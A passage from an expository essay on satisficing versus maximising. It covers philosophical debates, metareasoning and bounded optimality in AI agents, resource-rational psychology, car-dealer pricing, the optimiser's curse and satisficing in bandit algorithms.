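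This reply works against anyone who equates maximising with pursuing one's own good. It has less force against expected utility theory, because utility in that theory need not represent a person's own good. If Slote's hero prefers comfort to riches, he maximises utility by choosing comfort. The woman who gives up her life also maximises utility if that is what she prefers. The theory can easily accommodate the hero's choice, but this doesn't settle whether he has a good reason for his preference.

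Pettit thought that the hero has a reason to choose a comfortable life, because it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over a fortune. Slote answers that people can rationally choose one thing over another without a reason for preferring it. Otherwise they would be stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. He recalls reading that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes trying to decide whether to go up to a party by the left-hand staircase or the right. But the options in both examples are equally good, while the hero admits that a fortune would be better for him than comfort. Slote's other answer is more relevant. He says that for a moderate person, the fact that great wealth is far more than he needs can itself be a reason to turn it down, even if it would never persuade a maximiser.

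Slote also considers whether the hero suffers from weakness of will, which Donald Davidson defined roughly as doing one thing while believing another would be better. Slote replies that the hero believes only that a fortune would leave him better off, and need not believe that asking for it would have been the better thing to do.

Schmidtz sides with Pettit. In his example, a seller receives two satisfactory offers at the same time, $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. She can't justify taking the smaller offer by calling it satisfactory, because the larger one is satisfactory too. Schmidtz accepts that a commuter who is late for her train may grab any blouse from the closet, since comparing them isn't worth her time. He also accepts that someone might choose the more moderate of two options out of a preference for moderation. But he distrusts readers' sympathy for the seller who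 accepts at once. Refusing a good offer is risky in real markets, and people still sense that risk when a philosopher stipulates that it is absent.

The two simultaneous offers are a good test because the seller has nothing left to search for. If both are firm and the terms are otherwise the same, she saves no time, effort or worry by taking the lower one. In discussing a similar choice between 80,000 and 90,000 dollars, Slote says that a moderate seller can still take the higher price. He thinks there is something grubby about striving for more than a good price, but not about accepting more when a buyer offers it, and the seller can never be sure that she won't need the extra 10,000. He makes his bolder claim only about cases like the fairy tale, where the hero knows that he will never need more than he asks for.

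Even there, "good enough" does not justify the choice by itself. If the hero turns down a fortune because he dislikes excess, he has an understandable reason, but an economist can include that dislike in the hero's utility function. If he has nothing against a fortune and would be better off with one, Pettit's objection stands. The woman who sacrifices herself at least saves other people, whereas the hero's restraint need not benefit anyone. Slote is right that someone content with a known lesser good is not maximising their own good, and that saving on search costs cannot explain this contentment. But his examples do not show that it is rational to prefer the lesser good merely because it is good enough.

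## How should a limited agent decide how long to think?

The renter now has the papers for two flats. She could sign for one tonight, or spend the evening working out what the other would cost her in heating, bus fares and service charges. She already has all the figures she needs and would only have to do the calculation. When she decides whether to do it, she is metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

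In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, traced the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1971 Good distinguished perfect or "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". (His types have nothing to do with Type 1 and Type 2 processing in psychology.)

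To follow Good's advice, an agent must assign probabilities to the results of calculations she hasn't yet done. Standard theory doesn't allow this because it treats doubt about a mathematical truth as incoherent, which was Savage's difficulty with the bet on a remote digit of pi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way around this that Good proposed in 1983. The gambler imagines an accomplice who knows the digit but has told her too little to identify it. She can coherently be unsure what the accomplice knows, so she can give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The renter can treat her unfinished calculations in the same way.

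### The value of a computation

Russell had already worked on the problem with Eric Wefald. In 1989 Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the expected value of one more step of search in a game. In general terms, the value of a computation *c* is the expected improvement in the final decision, less the cost:

$$VOC(c) = E\left[\max_a \hat{U}_c(a)\right] - \max_a \hat{U}(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

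Here $\hat{U}(a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the expected utility of act *a*, and $\hat{U}_c(a)$ is the estimate she will have after the computation. She doesn't yet know what the new estimates will be, so she averages over the possible results. As long as some computation has a positive value, she should carry out the one with the highest value. When no computation does, she should stop and choose the act that looks best.

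Suppose the flat she knows well, A, is worth 10 to her. Flat B is worth 12 if its running costs are low and 6 if they are high, and she thinks the probability that they are low is 0.3. B's expected value is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8, so if she stopped now she would take A. If she does the sums and finds that B is worth 12, she will switch and gain 2. If B turns out to be worth 6, she will take A, as she would have anyway. The sums are therefore worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to her, and she should do them only if she values the evening they would take at less than that.

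Her uncertainty about B matters only if it could change her choice. If B were worth either 9 or −50, she would be far less sure of its value, but she would take A in both cases, so working it out would be pointless. Checking an option she already prefers can still be worthwhile. If B had a 0.9 probability of being worth 12 and a 0.1 probability of being worth 6, its expected value would be 11.4, and she would choose it without checking. If she did check, she would switch to A whenever B was worth 6 and gain 4, for an expected gain of 0.4.

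They would be worth most, about 1.33, if the probability were two thirds, because the two flats would then have the same expected value. But a tie alone doesn't make thinking worthwhile. Balfour's two staircases were also tied, and no amount of thought would have shown him that one was much better than the other.

This is the house seller's rule applied to thinking. She continues as long as she expects to gain more than she spends. It is a maximiser's rule, although some writers call it satisficing. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, Grassi (2026) uses "satisficing" for a rule that stops an agent's search once the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost of computing, and proves that the rule is optimal for the agent under certain conditions.

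### The cost of deciding what to compute

The renter can work out the figure of 0.6 in her head, but in harder problems, valuing a computation may take more work than carrying it out. Consider a chess program with a time limit for each move. To be rational in Good's second sense, it would have to examine positions in the sequence that leads to the best move it can find in time. But finding that sequence also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often a harder problem than choosing the move. Deciding how long to spend on finding the sequence would take computation too, and so on without end, as it did for Schmidtz's toothpaste shopper.

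One option is to estimate roughly how much further thinking is worth. Russell and Wefald valued each step of search as if it were the last one before the program moved. They tested this "single-step assumption" in the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs scored positions the same way, but Russell and Wefald's won convincingly and examined significantly fewer positions. That count excludes the effort of choosing which positions to examine, but they had designed their algorithm to keep that effort low.

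They also showed that the single-step assumption can fail when two computations are useful only together. Suppose B's value is the sum of two parts, one for heating and one for travel, and each part is equally likely to be 6 or 2. Flat A is still worth 10. If the renter checks the heating and finds that it is worth 6, B's expected value rises from 8 to 10, which only brings it level with A. A single check therefore cannot improve her decision, and under the single-step rule she would sign for A without checking anything. But there is one chance in four that both parts are good and B is worth 12. If each check takes time worth 0.1, she should check the heating first and check travel only if the heating is good. This plan gains her 0.5 on average and takes time worth 0.15, so she is 0.35 better off than if she had signed for A at once.

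An agent can also learn from experience which computations tend to be worthwhile. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes an algorithm that uses the fact that the value of the information lies between the value of the next step alone and the value of complete information. In the renter's case, these are 0 and 0.5. With practice, the algorithm learns to combine such estimates well. In tests, its choices came close to the best possible ones, and it remained useful even after counting the computation used by the metareasoning itself. Learning takes computation too, but the agent does most of it in advance and can reuse the result many times. Developers of language models that write out their reasoning face a similar choice about when the model should stop.

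### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising something else. They look for the best program, instead of the best action or the best train of thought. An agent with machine *M* is bounded-optimal for a set of environments **E** if it runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

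where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run. *V* is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs program *l* in those environments, including any harm from answering late.

In their example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one must have the best expected score under tournament rules, even if nobody can say which. No program on that computer could always find the perfect move before its time ran out. The best program simply runs, without having to establish that each step is worth taking.

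Russell and Subramanian could construct such programs for simple cases. In one example, a machine has three procedures, which produce answers of quality 0.2 after two seconds, 0.5 after five and 0.7 after seven. If it has exactly seven seconds, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time three times in ten, for an average quality of 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes half the time, for an average of 0.25. Running the two-second procedure before the five-second one also averages 0.25, because the gain from having an early answer exactly offsets the loss from delaying the better one.

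In one simulation, a mail sorter had to read the zip code on each letter before the next letter arrived. A well-chosen sequence of neural networks, running from quick and inaccurate to slow and accurate, gave it insurance against running out of time. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which both the sequence and the best single network did best, the sequence did about 7 per cent better with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly.

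One of their theorems also uses an aspiration level. A designer who wants one program that works under many kinds of time pressure can have it run the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If a specialised program would need *t* seconds, the general one will have completed a run at least that long before it has used 4*t* seconds, so it can match the specialised program on a machine four times as fast. It still needs a stopping rule. If the designer knows how much delay reduces the value of an answer, she can set an aspiration level equal to the quality that the specialised program would reach, and have the general program stop at the first answer that good. The program then satisfices, but it relies on its designer having worked out the best standard for it.

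Das, another computer scientist, supports bounded optimality as a goal but sees two obstacles. It is not obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and even with a list, finding the best program is usually intractable. Russell and Subramanian also expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complex agents. They proposed a looser standard, under which a program is acceptable if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it could match any rival running on the original machine.

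So the agent escapes the regress, but its designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program. She is in a better position than the agent, because she can spread her search time over every decision it will make. If she spends a thousand hours on a change that saves one second per letter, the sorter will have saved that much time after 3.6 million letters.

### The mind as a limited machine

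Psychologists have applied the same approach to people. In resource-rational analysis (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), a researcher starts from the problem that some mental process solves. She makes assumptions about which operations the mind can perform and what resources they use, then works out which strategy would make the best use of those resources. If people behave differently, she revises her assumptions. Lieder and Griffiths argue that such models can explain why people are so capable and yet often appear irrational. Some researchers also explain fast and slow thinking this way.

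*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of reasoning to explain an odd pattern in people's guesses. In an earlier experiment, participants guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Taken together, their answers closely matched the spread of real baking times. But each person seemed to have thought of only one or a few cakes, whereas statisticians often draw hundreds or thousands of samples from a distribution before they trust an estimate.

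In the simplest version of their model, a person chooses between two options, such as the bridge and the tunnel on the way to the airport. Each sample is a situation that she imagines, say one possible pattern of traffic, in which one of the routes is faster. The better bet is the faster route with probability *p*, and each sample favours it with the same probability. She takes whichever route most of her samples favour. With one sample, she is right if the imagined traffic and the real traffic favour the same route, which has a probability of

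$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, her chance of being right after one sample averages two thirds. She would be right half the time by guessing at random and three quarters of the time if she knew *p* exactly, so one sample gives her two thirds of the improvement that thinking could bring.

More samples also take longer. Suppose each sample takes her one second, acting on a decision takes five seconds, and she gains a point for every right answer and loses a point for every wrong one.

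| Samples per decision | Average accuracy | Seconds per decision | Net points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 10 | 2.6 |

With these pay-offs, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it is better to guess at random unless acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. (Using the averages in the table, the break-even point is three times as long.) They got nearly the same numbers for more flexible stopping rules, such as drawing samples until one option leads by a set margin. With as many as 32 options, one sample was still best over a wide range of ratios of acting time to sampling time, though the best number of samples rose faster as that ratio increased.

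The result assumes that the person has many such decisions to make and can use the time she saves. These assumptions fit a laboratory task with hundreds of trials better than they fit the renter, who will sign one lease. The result also assumes that all mistakes are about equally bad. In Russian roulette, someone who imagines a single spin of the cylinder will overlook the bullet five times in six. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may guard against such errors by thinking of extreme outcomes more often than they occur. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly argues that the availability bias, the tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind, could be a sensible use of limited time if it draws attention to the outcomes that matter most.

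Vul and colleagues do not claim that all thinking works this way. For example, people seem to draw on far more of what they know when they judge how similar two things are or reach for an object.

### Choosing the costs to fit

A sceptic may object that a researcher who can freely choose how much time and effort matter to an agent can make any behaviour look optimal. The renter's evening must have been worth less than 0.6 to her if she does the sums for flat B, and more if she doesn't. If a driver imagines five patterns of traffic instead of one, the effort of drawing extra samples must have mattered little to him. The researcher can never be wrong, because she has inferred these values from the behaviour she wants to explain.

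Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, makes the related complaint that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from recommending a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. A researcher may assume an optimal strategy to find hypotheses worth testing, but the assumption is not evidence that people are optimal.

The sceptic's objection no longer holds if the researcher measures separately how long thinking and acting take. She could time how long people take to consider one possibility in one task, then use that figure unadjusted to predict how many they will consider in another. In the two-option model with equal gains and losses, people should draw one sample if acting takes five times as long as sampling once, and three if it takes twenty times as long. If they drew one in both cases, the researcher could not make the model fit by assuming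 a different sampling time.

Vul and colleagues estimated how long a sample takes rather than measuring it. They reasoned that most experimental trials last a few seconds and that considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, a ratio of about ten, and they called this estimate "speculation". The best number of samples changes from one to three at a ratio of roughly ten, so even a modest error in the estimate could alter the prediction.

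They had better evidence that people think more when more is at stake. They reanalysed 25 earlier experiments in which participants repeatedly chose between options that paid off with different probabilities. The estimated number of samples rose with the stakes (correlation 0.61, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). For this test they did not need to know how much time or effort a sample takes, provided that samples did not take less in the experiments with higher stakes. However, they had to infer the number of samples from people's choices, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

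The model also accounts for how people respond when they have more options. Their response times rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, and their accuracy falls if the experiment lets them trade speed against accuracy. Vul and colleagues found both effects in the optimal strategy across a range of sample costs. An older explanation, that people slow down to keep their accuracy constant, accounts for the slower responses but not for the fall in accuracy.

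Even after measuring how long sampling takes, a researcher has to make other assumptions. Vul and colleagues assumed that every value of *p* between 0.5 and 1 was equally likely. If *p* were always 0.7, three samples would beat one once acting took about four times as long as sampling, rather than about ten times as long. To predict how long people should think, the researcher therefore has to find out how difficult their decisions usually are, just as Das's designer has to know which problems the agent will face.

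## When does aiming for good enough do better than aiming for the best?

Satisficing can do better than aiming for the best only if finding the best option takes time or effort, or if the agent can't tell which option is best. Artinger and colleagues focus on the second case. They argue that under risk, when the agent knows all the odds, optimisation is the standard and satisficing often falls short of it. But under uncertainty, or when a problem is intractable, nobody can work out the best option, and a satisficing rule may do better than a more complex method.

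Under uncertainty, a maximiser can only choose the option that looks best in her model of the world. That option may not be the best, so a cruder rule can sometimes lead to a better choice.

### Why a rough rule can beat a careful estimate

Artinger and colleagues explain this with a standard result from statistics, which splits the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible error}$$

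Prediction error comes from bias, variance and noise. Bias is how far a method's predictions would be from the true value if they were averaged over many different training samples. Variance is how much its predictions would change from one sample to the next. Noise is random variation in the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

Suppose a car dealer wants to know the average price of a certain model in his town. He has records of four local sales, and prices for the model have a standard deviation of 2,000 euros. The average of the four has no bias, but its variance is 2,000² / 4, so it will typically be off by 1,000 euros. The national average comes from thousands of sales and has almost no variance, but it is 600 euros too high for his town. He will usually get closer with the national average. Once he has twelve local sales, he should switch to the local average.

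Under risk the agent has nothing to estimate, so there is no variance to reduce and a biased rule can only do harm. Under uncertainty a simple rule may gain more from its low variance than it loses through bias. The simple rule may also have little bias. If a flat's location counts for 4 points, a second bedroom for 2 and a balcony for 1, the flat with the better location always wins, so a renter who looks only at location makes the same choice as one who adds up the points.

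Artinger and colleagues report many comparisons in which simple rules predicted new data at least as well as complex methods. Marketing managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for a set number of days won't come back. Across 60 datasets, this kind of rule predicted future events better than logistic regression or random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. In another comparison, none of the sophisticated portfolio models, given ten years of data, consistently outperformed splitting money equally among the available assets. However, the advantage of simple rules depends on scarce data, and in tests on 63 datasets it vanished as the samples grew.

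These results support simple rules more than they support satisficing. The investor who splits her money equally has no aspiration level and does not search, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge. The marketing rule does have a threshold, which they call an aspiration level, but the manager uses it to sort customers, not to decide when to stop searching. A simulation by the economist Ulrich Witt is closer to what Simon had in mind. Some of his firms maximised expected profit, some satisficed when they set prices, and some repeated what had worked before. Which kind survived depended strongly on the starting conditions, and the maximisers did not dominate.

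The case from intractability also needs care, because a problem with too many options to check one by one can sometimes still be solved exactly. Artinger and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest route through 50 cities, for which there are more than $10^{62}$ possibilities. No known method is fast for every set of cities, but mathematicians have methods that rule out most routes without examining them. In 2006 a team used such methods to find the shortest tour through 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest. A driver who always goes to the nearest city she has not yet visited will get a decent route, though typically one about a quarter longer than necessary. A driver with the right software should therefore optimise a 50-city route, and one without it can reasonably use the nearest-city rule.

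### How car dealers set their prices

Artinger and colleagues' main example of satisficing in the stricter sense comes from the used-car trade. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed BMW 320s and 730s on a large German website for 15 months from December 2010. Their sample contains 16,356 cars from 628 dealers. Each car matched at least one other on 27 advertised attributes, so the researchers could compare its price with those of near-identical cars.

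A car dealer's pricing can be described with three numbers: the starting price, how long he holds it, and how much he cuts it if the car doesn't sell. The price is his aspiration level, because he sells to the first buyer who will pay it. On average, dealers set their starting price almost halfway between those of the cheapest and most expensive matching cars, and only about 12 per cent started at or near the bottom. Dealers who changed their prices cut them by an average of 3.4 per cent at a time.

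| Pricing pattern | Share of dealers | Share of cars | How long the dealer holds a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts at fixed intervals | 51% | 64% | 24 days on average |
| Cuts at shortening intervals | 27% | 31% | 47 days, then 40, then 37 |
| No change | 19% | 3% | Until the car goes |
| Other | 3% | 2% | No common pattern |

Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97 per cent of dealers use an aspiration-level rule. That figure includes the 19 per cent who never changed a price and so never adjusted their aspiration level. Simon's seller starts high and comes down, as did 78 per cent of the dealers, who offered 95 per cent of the cars. Artinger and Gigerenzer also interviewed 55 dealers, 88 per cent of whom said they reviewed prices at fixed intervals. Most of these looked at market information before deciding on a cut.

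The rival explanation is a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian, in which some buyers know all the prices and take the cheapest offer, while others buy without comparing. A seller who always charged the same price would be easy to undercut, so each seller picks prices at random within a range. Varian's model fits the overall pattern of market prices better than the other two that Artinger and Gigerenzer tried. But individual dealers choosing prices at random would raise them about as often as they lowered them, and 97 per cent of the changes were cuts.

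Varian's model is not the only way to maximise, though. In 1986 the economist Edward Lazear showed that a seller who doesn't know what buyers will pay can maximise expected revenue by starting high and then cutting. Suppose a dealer has two periods in which to sell a car, and the most that buyers will pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If he asks *p* in the first period and fails to sell, he knows that the figure is below *p*, and his best second price is *p*/2. His expected revenue is

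$$p(1-p) + \frac{p^2}{4}$$

which is greatest when *p* is 2/3. He should therefore ask 2/3 and then 1/3, for an expected revenue of 1/3. If he kept to a single price, he could expect at most 1/4. Falling prices therefore do not show that a dealer is satisficing.

What Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox" is harder to explain if dealers maximise. One of them found two BMWs of the same age and mileage at the same dealership, one over 10 per cent cheaper than the other. For 14 per cent of the cars in the data, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. This happens if a dealer times price cuts separately for each car. A dealer who learned from failed sales, as in Lazear's model, would use what the car listed first had taught him to price the one listed later. However, some of the twins may have differed in ways that buyers noticed, since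 Artinger and Gigerenzer rounded mileage to the nearest 10,000 kilometres.

Artinger and Gigerenzer also argue that dealers adapt the rule to their local market. Each additional competitor in a region shortened the time dealers held a price by about 3 per cent, which makes sense if dealers can learn faster where there is more to observe. But local conditions and dealership characteristics together explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in that time, and even less of the variation in starting prices and price cuts. Artinger and Gigerenzer describe their evidence that the rule earns more than Varian's random pricing as "first evidence". Even if the rule does earn more, a dealer who used Lazear's pricing method might earn more still.

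### The optimiser's curse

A dealer who asks too much for a car finds out when it doesn't sell. Someone who chooses once from a list of estimates may not discover her mistake until she has committed. She is especially likely to be disappointed if she picks the highest estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It is a simple case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once it is optimised.

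Suppose ten flats are equally good, and a renter rates each one from its advertisement. Her errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is right on average, but the highest is probably too high by chance. It overstates the flat's value by about 1.54 on average. With a hundred flats, the average overstatement rises to about 2.5.

In this example the renter loses nothing by choosing the top-ranked flat, because the others are no better. But she might pay too much for it, or give up a good flat she already has.

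Satisficing doesn't protect her from the curse. If she takes the first flat rated above 1, she also favours flats whose ratings are too high by chance, and the rating of the one she takes will overstate its value by about 1.53, almost as much as if she had picked the highest-rated of ten. A lower standard would reduce the overstatement, but only because she would be accepting lower ratings.

She can remove the bias by shrinking her ratings towards the average. If the true values of flats are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation $\tau$, and her errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, her best estimate of a flat's value is

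$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{rating} - m)$$

When all the flats are equally good, $\tau$ is 0 and she should ignore the ratings. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, she should halve each rating's distance from the average. The highest of ten ratings will then be about 2.18 above the average, and the flat itself will be about 1.09 above it, which matches the corrected estimate. The correction keeps the flats in the same order, so she still chooses the one with the highest rating, but she no longer expects it to be as good as its rating.

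The correction can change her choice when she knows more about some flats than others. Suppose *m* is 0 and $\tau$ is 1. She rates one flat 3 from a blurred photograph alone, so $\sigma$ is 2. She rates another 1.5 after visiting it, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. The first rating shrinks to 0.6 and the second to 1.2, so she should take the flat she has visited.

The optimiser's curse is therefore a reason not to take estimates at face value, but a maximiser can correct them, so the curse alone doesn't justify satisficing. To make the correction, she needs to know how much flats differ and how large her errors tend to be. If she underestimates her errors, she will shrink the ratings too little, and some of the bias will remain.

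### Choosing without probabilities

An agent with no idea of the probabilities can instead try to limit her regret, which is the difference between the best result she could have had and the one she gets. Under the minimax-regret rule, she picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The economist Charles Manski used this rule in *Optimize, Satisfice, or Choose Without Deliberation?* (2017) to compare the three strategies in his title. In a simple version, the renter knows only that each flat is worth between 0 and 100 to her. She can pay to find the best one, pay less to find one that meets her standard, or sign for any flat at once.

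If she finds the best flat, her only regret is the cost of the search. If she signs at once, she could end up with a flat worth 0 when another was worth 100, so her largest possible regret is 100. If she satisfices with a standard of *a*, she might accept a flat worth exactly *a* when another was worth 100, a loss of 100 − *a*. Or she might learn that no flat meets her standard and have to take one without knowing its value. The best flat might then be worth almost *a* and hers nothing, a loss of almost *a*. Setting *a* at 50 minimises the larger of these losses, so her largest possible regret is 50 plus the cost of satisficing.

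| Cost of finding the best | Cost of satisficing | Largest regret if she optimises | Largest regret if she satisfices | Largest regret if she signs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | **40** | 60 | 100 |
| 70 | 10 | 70 | **60** | 100 |
| 110 | 55 | 110 | 105 | **100** |

For someone choosing a flat, satisficing is the best approach when it takes little effort and optimising takes much more. If both take too much effort, she should sign for any flat without thinking about it. This comparison of effort justifies satisficing without relying on probabilities and also explains where her standard for a good enough flat comes from.

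But she still has to know the range of possible values and the cost of each strategy. The rule is also based only on the worst case. If nearly every flat in the city were worth between 45 and 55, she would lose little by signing at once, but under the rule she would still satisfice at the costs in the second row.

### Learning by trying the options

Sometimes the agent can learn how good an option is only by trying it. For example, a website choosing between two headlines can measure how popular each is by showing it to visitors. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, and they call each option an arm. It is one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program has to balance exploring arms it has tried little against using the one that has done best so far.

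Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, discuss two ways to measure how well a program does. Regret here is the total that it loses by not always choosing the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm chosen in round *t*, the regret after *T* rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

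Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls from a target *S*:

$$R_T^S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(S - \mu_{a_t},\, 0)$$

Suppose one arm pays out with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.7, and the target is 0.5, so both arms are good enough. A satisficer that tries the 0.6 arm first and finds that it pays out more than half the time has no reason to try the other. After 10,000 rounds on that arm, its satisficing regret is 0 and its ordinary regret is 1,000.

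A maximiser can't stop exploring so soon, because the arm that looks worse may have given low rewards by chance. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much exploration is needed. For these two arms, a program that does well whatever the rewards are must, in the long run, try the worse arm about 44 ln *T* times in *T* rounds. That is about 400 times in 10,000 rounds and about 600 in a million. Each try loses 0.1 on average, so the maximiser loses about 40 in 10,000 rounds, far less than the satisficer does. The satisficer does better only if rewards above the target have no extra value, or if exploring has some other drawback that the regret doesn't include.

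Satisficing has a clear advantage when only meeting the target matters, as Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner proved in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023). Their program chooses among the arms whose average reward so far meets the target. If none do, it explores like a standard maximising program, favouring arms that have a high average or few trials. If at least one arm's true average reward meets the target, the program's satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds it plays. If no arm's does, its ordinary regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for a good maximiser.

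There can be a fixed limit because bad luck will make the program leave a good enough arm only a limited number of times. Suppose a third arm pays out with probability 0.3. After a run of bad luck, the program might switch to it from the 0.6 arm. But the chance that the 0.6 arm's average is below 0.5 after *n* tries is at most $e^{-0.02n}$, and these chances add up to less than 50, however many tries there are. If the target were 0.59, the same sum would be about 5,000, because it would take far more tries to show reliably that the 0.6 arm was good enough.

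Russo and Van Roy make a different case for satisficing in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2022). They point out that programs designed to find the best arm can do badly when time is short and a nearly optimal arm is much easier to find. For example, a program might have an unlimited supply of arms, each with a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One try reveals an arm's reward. Thompson sampling, a popular method, randomly draws a plausible value for every arm and plays the arm with the highest. Some untried arm always gets a higher value than the best one found so far, so the program tries a new arm in every round and earns 0.5 on average. A satisficer that keeps the first arm worth at least 0.9 will find one after about ten tries and earn about 0.905 a round over 100 rounds.

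The right standard depends on how many rounds are left. For 100 rounds, the best fixed standard is 0.9, but for ten rounds it is about 0.7. As in the house seller's problem, a maximiser of total reward would also stop at a good arm. Russo and Van Roy's argument therefore counts only against always searching for the best arm.

Target-based programs can also run into trouble when no arm meets the target. Shinriki and colleagues studied a rule that gives each arm the value

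$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar{r}_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of rounds spent on arm *i* so far and $\bar{r}_i$ is its average reward. The program always plays the arm with the highest value. When an arm exceeds the target, playing it more often raises its value, so the program tends to stay with it. When every arm falls short, a rarely tried arm has a value closer to zero than an equally poor one that the program has tried often, so the program explores.

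If the target lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best arms, only the best arm is good enough, and earlier work proved that the satisficing rule's ordinary regret then stays finite. This is better than a maximiser can do, because its regret must grow logarithmically. But setting such a target, for example 0.65 for arms that average 0.6 and 0.7, gives the satisficing rule information that the maximiser doesn't have.

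If the target is 1 instead, the program never settles on one arm. It keeps dividing its time so that each arm's share multiplied by its shortfall is about the same. The shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.3, so it plays the worse arm in about three rounds out of seven for as long as it runs. Shinriki and colleagues found the same problem in 1,000 simulations with eight arms and a target of 1, where regret kept growing at a steady rate. This is a weakness of their rule with a fixed target, and other satisficing programs can avoid it. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's program switches to ordinary exploration when no arm is good enough.

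Shinriki and colleagues reduced the regret by letting the program lower its target, as Simon's house seller lowers his price. The target stays above the average of the best arm so far, but moves closer to it as evidence grows that the other arms are worse. If the observed averages were 0.6 and 0.7, the target would fall from 1 to about 0.88 after 20 tries of the worse arm and to about 0.71 after 100. With a target of 0.71, the program would play the worse arm in roughly one round in ten. In the simulations with eight arms, the adjusted rule had less regret than an improved version of Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's program. But the proof of finite regret applies only to a fixed target, so nobody has yet shown that the adjusted rule will always do well.

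## Do people satisfice, and does it make them happier?

Researchers have to infer a person's stopping rule from what she does, and they can learn little about it from her final choice. If a renter signs for flat B, she may have viewed every flat and liked B best, or she may have stopped at B because it was good enough.

Watching a person choose repeatedly may not show whether she satisfices. Suppose flats A, B and C would all satisfy her, and an observer offers her different combinations of them. If she always views them in alphabetical order, she will take A whenever it is on offer and B whenever A is missing, just like a maximiser who prefers A to B and B to C. If the order varies and the observer can't see it, she may take any of the flats on offer, so no set of choices could count against the idea that she satisfices. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*,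 therefore proposed recording how a person's provisional choice changes while she is still deciding.

### An experiment with sums

Also in 2011, Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, used this method with students at New York University. Each student saw a list of 10, 20 or 40 options on a screen. Every option was an amount of money written out as a sum in words, such as "seven plus five minus four minus one", with either three or seven additions and subtractions. The amounts averaged about 4 dollars, but a few were much larger, up to 35. Unlike with the renter's flats, the researchers knew which option on each list was best, since everyone could be expected to prefer more money to less.

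In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students took as long as they liked, and only their final choices counted towards their pay. They missed the best option in about 38 per cent of rounds and gave up an average of 3.12 dollars a round. When they chose from forty of the harder sums, they missed the best one 65 per cent of the time.

In the main experiment, 76 students had up to two minutes to select an option and could change their selection freely. The computer recorded as their choice whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they were not told. A student who found an option worth 9 dollars therefore had a reason to select it at once, even if she meant to keep looking for a better one. Her selections thus recorded the best option she had found at each point in her search.

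If students work out the options one at a time, they should switch only to options worth more than the one they have. For 68 of the 76, the switches fitted this pattern better than at least 95 per cent of simulated students who switched at random. A satisficer should also keep searching while her selection is worth less than her threshold, and stop once it is worth more. Caplin and colleagues pooled the choices of the 68 students and estimated one threshold for each kind of list:

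| Options on the list | Threshold with three operations | Threshold with seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
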